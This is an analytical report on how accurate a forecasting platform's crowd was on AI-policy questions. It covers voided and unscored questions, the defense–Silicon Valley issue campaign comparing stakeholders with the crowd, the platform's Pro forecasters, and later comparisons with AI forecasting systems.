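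The defense contracts question shows roughly how much late data can change a total. The platform first recorded $302.8 million for the second half of 2020, but the RAND Forecasting Initiative archive lists the final answer as between $400 million and $500 million, which is 32 to 65 percent higher. If grants had grown by the same proportion, they would have totaled $55 million to $68 million, and the crowd's forecast would still have been at least 39 percent too high. For the crowd to be right, late records would have had to more than double the recorded grants total. The crowd probably overestimated the grants, but by less than the platform's figures suggest.

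### The questions that never got an answer

AI questions also went unscored for reasons other than late data. Administrators voided the 2021 question on defense AI research contracts because they "Lost access to BGOV data," meaning the Bloomberg Government service, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative page. They had planned to use the data available on April 1, 2022, because federal contract records can arrive up to 90 days late. The 2020 question *How much will the U.S. government spend on surveillance-related AI grants* also went unscored, because of back-filled data. A question on US exports of chipmaking equipment in the first half of 2021 went unscored because of a data error, but staff reissued it for 2022.

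*What percentage of U.S. AI publications will have a Chinese co-author* (2021), a RAND Forecasting Initiative question about 2022, closed to forecasts in April 2022. As of December 2025, the staff had neither resolved nor voided it.

The platform left Georgetown in January 2022, which may explain some of this. Answering the co-authorship question required Dimensions data and a model that CSET had trained to recognize AI papers. The contracts answer was also due after the move, and the new operators may not have had the same subscriptions or tools.

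None of the stated reasons has anything to do with how well the crowd was doing, and there is no sign that administrators cancelled questions to hide bad forecasts. But missing scores can unintentionally make a track record look better than it should. When the crowd made its last forecasts on the 2022 co-authorship question, the staff had already announced the 2021 answer of 15 to 17 percent, yet the crowd gave a 54 percent chance that the 2022 share would exceed 18 percent. If the share had stayed at its 2021 level, the Brier score would have been 0.67 or 1.05, depending on which side of 16 percent it fell. Either score would have slightly worsened the table's average, to between 0.51 and 0.53.

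The crowd may have had a good reason for its forecast. The staff resolved the 2021 question on January 3, 2022, three days after the year ended, using the same database whose late entries had spoiled the grants questions. The graph on the 2022 question updated as the data changed, so forecasters may have seen a higher, revised share for 2021. Without an answer for 2022, we can't tell whether they persisted in an error or had better information than the official result was based on.

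The gaps in the record are largest for government spending on AI. All three spending questions that ran into 2021, on defense contracts, defense grants and surveillance-related grants, ended without a score. Apart from the issue campaign's metric on Big Tech's defense contracts, the only scored spending questions were two about the second half of 2020, and the values first recorded for them were probably or certainly incomplete. Administrators voided the question that would have tested whether the crowd learned from its miss on grants.

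The second question on US-China research collaboration also went unscored. Only one chip trade question did, and it had a scored replacement for 2022. Four of the five unscored questions relied on commercial databases, while the chip trade questions used public United Nations figures. The scored questions are therefore weighted toward subjects with free, stable public statistics, which may not be the subjects policymakers most needed forecasts about.

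## The crowd compared with experts, selected forecasters and AI models

To be useful to policymakers, a forecasting crowd needs to beat a formula and also tell them something that the experts they already have can't. In 2021, CSET ran the platform's most detailed comparison of the crowd with experts, on whether the US Department of Defense and Silicon Valley would grow closer.

### The issue campaign

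*Wisdom of the Crowd as Arbiter of Expert Disagreement* (Page, 2021) describes the exercise, which CSET called an issue campaign. CSET looked for people with informed and conflicting views, and found some of them using Elicit, an AI research assistant. It asked them what a better relationship would look like and what might help or damage it, then turned their answers into 19 metrics that could be forecast. Seventeen stakeholders from defense, industry and academia then completed a survey. Their employers included Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Palantir, and at least two worked at CSET.

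Ten of the 17 expected the relationship to improve over the next five years, five expected no change and two expected it to get worse. CSET looked for metrics that the ten optimists and the other seven forecast differently, and used the crowd's forecasts to judge between the two groups. By November 4, 2021, 382 forecasters had made more than 2,700 forecasts on the platform.

The two camps differed by a statistically significant margin on three metrics: Americans' confidence in the military, the revenue of the five "Big Tech" companies and the value of those companies' defense contracts. On all three, the crowd was closer to the seven who did not expect an improvement. But the crowd is only useful as an arbiter if it is more accurate than the two camps, and CSET's report measured agreement, not accuracy. Page and Aiken (2021), in *What is the Future of the U.S. Department of Defense-Silicon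 Valley Relationship?*, had expected to compare both groups with the actual outcomes as the questions resolved. The table makes this comparison for eight of the metrics, using the crowd's forecasts as of November 4, 2021.

| Metric | Stakeholders | Crowd | Outcome | Closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Tech revenue, year to mid-2024 | $2.5 trillion | $2.3 trillion | About $1.7 trillion | Crowd |
| Defense Innovation Unit transitions, 2023 | 14.8 | 19.6 | 10 | Stakeholders |
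| Private US tech funding, year to mid-2024 | $183 billion | $239 billion | No comparable figure ($250.5 billion in the year to mid-2022) | Unknown |
| US tech startup funding, year to mid-2024 | $56 billion | $77.5 billion | No comparable figure ($77.3 billion in the year to mid-2022) | Unknown |
| China-US ratio of top 1% AI papers, 2023 | 0.98 | 1.02 | Voided (0.92 in 2021) | Unknown |
| Highly cited US AI papers with defense grants, 2023 | 3.5% | 5.6% | Unresolved (4.4% in 2021) | Unknown |
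| SMIC revenue from chips of 28 nm or smaller, year to mid-2024 | 16.4% | 19.9% | Unresolved (15.1% in 2021) | Unknown |
| Big Tech defense contracts, year to mid-2024 | $1.6 billion | $1.4 billion | Voided | Unknown |

Only two of the eight have an outcome for the period that both groups forecast, and each group won one.

The groups forecast under different conditions. For metrics with historical data, each stakeholder chose one of five bands around a trend projection, from "much below trend" to "much above trend". Page converted each band to its middle percentile and averaged the results, so the stakeholders' figures are approximations, while the crowd gave exact numbers. The crowd also had later information, because the stakeholders had finished by mid-August 2021.

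### Where the outcomes are known

The crowd and the stakeholders both greatly overestimated Big Tech's revenue. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *How will the combined annual revenue of Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Facebook* (2021) covers the revenue of those four companies and Microsoft over four quarters. The staff never resolved the question, but the companies' published results come to about $1.7 trillion for the year to June 2024. The crowd forecast about $2.3 trillion, which was about $600 billion too high, and the stakeholders were about $800 billion too high. The seven less optimistic stakeholders did as well as the crowd, also forecasting $2.3 trillion. A trend projection would also have been much too high, since Page and Aiken put the stakeholders' average near its center, at the 54th percentile.

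The crowd later moved in the right direction, cutting its forecast for the same period to $1.94 trillion by August 2022, when forecasting closed. Its 80 percent range was $1.36 trillion to $3.34 trillion. The stakeholders answered only once, so we can't tell whether they would also have lowered their forecast. The crowd had earlier made a forecast that was too low. Its mean forecast for the first half of 2021 was $551 billion, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative, although the five companies had taken in $631 billion in the previous six months.

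The stakeholders forecast more accurately than the crowd on a question about the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that helps the military adopt commercial technology. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *How will the number of Defense Innovation Unit transitions change* (2021) counts as transitions successful prototypes that lead to large purchases. There were 10 in fiscal 2023, according to C4ISRNET's *Pentagon technology hub sees lower transition rate, higher value deals*. The crowd's error was twice the stakeholders', and even its last forecast, 17.7 in April 2022, was further off than theirs.

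Counts this small vary a lot from year to year. The unit had 11 transitions in 2020, eight in fiscal 2021 (Edwards, 2022, *DIU reports 31% rise in awarded prototype other transaction contracts*) and 17 in fiscal 2022. Repeating the 2020 figure would have been more accurate than either group's forecast. The count is also a weak sign of how the relationship is going, because business could grow while the count fell. One of the ten transitions in 2023 led to a contract worth up to $350 million, the largest award in the unit's history.

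### Where they are not

The crowd expected much more private tech funding than the stakeholders did, partly because it had newer data. Figures for the second quarter of 2021, published after the stakeholders had answered, showed annual funding up 25 percent on the previous quarter. Funding then reached $250.5 billion in the year to mid-2022, above both groups' forecasts for 2024. The crowd's higher forecast was closer to that figure, but funding can fall as quickly as it rises, so the crowd's forecast may not have been the closer one in 2024.

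It would also be hard to settle now. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *How will annual money raised by private U.S. tech companies change* (2021) relies on Crunchbase data as recorded 30 days after each period, when the database usually has about 80 percent of new funding. A 2024 total looked up today would be too high because it would include entries added later.

Both groups expected China to come close to matching the United States in top AI papers by 2023. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *How will the ratio of China-authored to U.S.-authored highly cited* (2021) divides the number of Chinese papers among the most cited 1 percent by the number of American ones, and counts joint papers for both countries. The ratio was 0.92 in 2021. Administrators then voided the rest of the question because the dataset was no longer available, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Even with an answer,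 it would have been hard to tell which group was better, because their forecasts were so close.

The stakeholders and the crowd disagreed more about defense grants for AI research. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *How will the percentage of highly cited U.S. AI publications* (2021) tracks the share of papers in the top 10 percent by citations that had Pentagon support. The stakeholders expected a long decline to continue, while the crowd expected the share to stay around 5.6 percent. The share fell to 4.4 percent in 2021, as the stakeholders' view implied, but that was about halfway between the two forecasts for 2023. Some of the fall may come from a difference in measurement. According to a clarification from the RAND Forecasting Initiative, the staff fixed each year's share at the end of that year, whereas the historical figures included citations from later years.

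The most damaging gap is the question on Big Tech's defense contracts, which administrators voided after losing access to Bloomberg Government. As a result, the crowd's forecast on the campaign's central disagreement was never tested. Of all the metrics, this one correlated most strongly with the stakeholders' overall outlook, at 0.7. The optimists expected $1.9 billion a year by mid-2024, and the crowd expected $1.4 billion. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *How will the combined annual dollar amount of DoD contracts* (2021) gives $878 million for the year to March 2021, so even the crowd expected growth of almost 60 percent.

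Two of the campaign's yes-or-no questions also have no recorded answer. The stakeholders gave a 46 percent chance that employees at a Big Tech company would protest its defense work within a year, while the crowd gave 25 percent. The crowd gave a 17 percent chance that the US military would acknowledge using an autonomous drone to identify and attack a person, while the stakeholders gave 10 percent. The archive lists both questions as suspended, in RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will there be an organized employee protest* (2022) and *Will the U.S. military acknowledge using an autonomously operated drone* (2021).

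The crowd did slightly better than the stakeholders on China. It gave an 8 percent chance that China would seize a Taiwanese-held feature in the South China Sea within six months, while the stakeholders gave 16 percent, and China did not seize one. Both groups gave a 9 percent chance of a Chinese attack on Vietnam, India or Taiwan, which also did not happen. These two outcomes are weak evidence about the accuracy of such low forecasts.

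Page read most of the crowd's forecasts as more pessimistic about the relationship than the stakeholders' were. The Pentagon's 2025 awards to four AI companies suggest that the optimists were right, at least about business between the Pentagon and AI companies. CSET never asked the crowd to forecast the relationship as a whole, so the crowd can't be scored on it. But a policymaker who had used the crowd's answers to judge the relationship would probably have been too pessimistic.

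### The crowd's forecasts for 2021 and 2022

The campaign also produced short-range forecasts that the platform did score. CSET published no stakeholder figures for the same periods, so the table compares the crowd only with the outcomes and equal odds.

| Metric | Period | Crowd's middle estimate | Outcome | Crowd's probability for the correct range | Brier score | Equal odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
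| Private US tech funding | Year to end of 2021 | $189 billion | $246.9 billion | 11% | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Private US tech funding | Year to mid-2022 | $200 billion | $250.5 billion | 17% | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| US tech startup funding | Year to end of 2021 | $54 billion | $67.2 billion | 17% | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| US tech startup funding | Year to mid-2022 | $58 billion | $77.3 billion | 11% | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| SMIC revenue from chips of 28 nm or smaller | Year to end of 2021 | 12.5% | 15.1% | 18% | 0.77 | 0.92 |
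| China-US ratio of top 1% AI papers | 2021 | About 0.90 | 0.92 | 22% | 0.72 | 0.93 |
| Highly cited US AI papers with defense grants | 2021 | 5.3% | 4.4% | 21% | 0.73 | 0.90 |

The crowd averaged 0.82, against 0.92 for equal odds. These scores look worse than those for the platform's other questions partly because the software divided each forecast into 10 to 15 ranges instead of four or five. With ranges this narrow, even a good forecast puts only modest probability on the right one. Equal odds are also a very weak benchmark here. On RAND Forecasting Initiative's *How will the percentage of SMIC revenue from 28 nm chips* (2021), equal odds meant a one in 12 chance that China's leading chipmaker would earn over 60 percent of its revenue from these more advanced chips.

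The crowd's middle estimate was very close for the ratio of top AI papers, but all four of its middle estimates for funding were 19 to 25 percent too low. The funding estimates should have been closer, because each figure was a four-quarter total and some of those quarters were already over. Forecasting for the year to the end of 2021 closed on October 1, when only one quarter remained. The final figure for private tech funding, $246.9 billion, was still above the top of the crowd's 80 percent range, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative.

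The crowd was also slow to respond to new data. When forecasting closed at the end of March, its estimate for startup funding in the year to mid-2022 was $58 billion, although Crunchbase data from late January had put the total for 2021 at $67.2 billion. Forecasters who never updated their forecasts may have held the average down.

The startup question also shows how much the crowd's measured accuracy depends on staff recording the correct outcome. According to a notice on RAND Forecasting Initiative's *How will annual money raised by U.S. tech startups change* (2021), staff first recorded $39.1 billion for the year to mid-2022, then corrected it to $77.3 billion about a week later and rescored the forecasts. With the wrong figure, the crowd would have looked far too optimistic about startups when it was actually too pessimistic.

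### The Pro forecasters

The platform also compared its best forecasters with everyone else. In 2021 it had 50 "Pros", the people whose forecasts had been most accurate the year before. INFER's *Looking back* (2023) reports 85 Pros in 2023. In its review of 2024, the RAND Forecasting Initiative reported that a group of 50 Pros had consistently beaten the crowd over the season.

Choosing forecasters for their past accuracy can identify skill if they are then tested on new questions, because those who were only lucky should not keep doing well. If RAND picked its 2024 Pros on earlier results and kept the group fixed, their lead is evidence that skill lasts. If it added or dropped people during the year based on their results, the lead would partly reflect that selection. The review describes the Pros as "top-performing" but gives no selection dates.

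Luck is a bigger problem when people have answered few questions. According to the RAND Forecasting Initiative, 17 of the top 20 people on the platform's AI leaderboard in about September 2024 had forecast on three questions or fewer, including 12 who had forecast on only one. Recruiting AI forecasters from the top of that list would have meant choosing mostly people with one good result. The leader, who averaged a relative Brier score of about −0.04 over 21 questions, had a much more convincing record than the person in third place, who scored −0.76 on a single question.

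The Pros' lead may also come partly from effort. The platform paid them and assigned them topics each month, so they probably updated their forecasts more often than volunteers did, and a recent forecast has an advantage over an old one. RAND's evidence is a chart of the Pros' relative Brier score, which doesn't show that they beat the combined crowd forecast that policymakers received. The review also doesn't give a separate result for AI.

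The size of the Pros' advantage is also unclear. INFER reported that they improved their relative Brier score by 0.447 points over the 2023 season. If that is a running total across questions, like the one in the 2024 chart, the gain is small. It would average less than 0.01 per question over 50 questions, and the platform had 115 questions that year.

### Other crowds, RAND's analysts and AI models

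In 2023 INFER and Cosmic Bazaar, the British government's forecasting program, posted some of the same questions on biofuels, AI and the future of the internet. INFER's review mentions "comparative insight" from the two communities but gives no scores for either. It also describes "striking differences" between the crowd's forecasts on the immediate risks of AI and those of people at the Phoenix Challenge, a seminar for officials and policy experts funded by the Defense Department. These differences don't show which group was right.

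In late 2024, RAND researchers were comparing crowd forecasts with those of RAND analysts on whether China could make advanced lithography tools, the machines that print circuits onto chips. Think Tank Weekly (2026) summarizes a RAND report, probably on the same study, that compared crowd forecasts on this subject with a Delphi exercise, in which experts typically give estimates, see one another's reasoning and revise. According to the summary, which doesn't name the platform or give any scores, the experts were slightly more accurate. The forecasts were for 2026 and 2030, so this result can cover only the 2026 forecasts.

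*Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi and colleagues, 2024) and ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems with people, also used the platform's questions to test AI forecasters. Both included questions from other sources, so their overall results don't measure this crowd's accuracy. Results from 2024 are also too old to show how people and AI compare today.

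AI systems have since caught up with strong human forecasters. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026), Ben Wilson reported a statistical tie between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots on the forecasting site Metaculus. The RAND Forecasting Initiative platform has closed, so its crowd can no longer be compared live with these systems.
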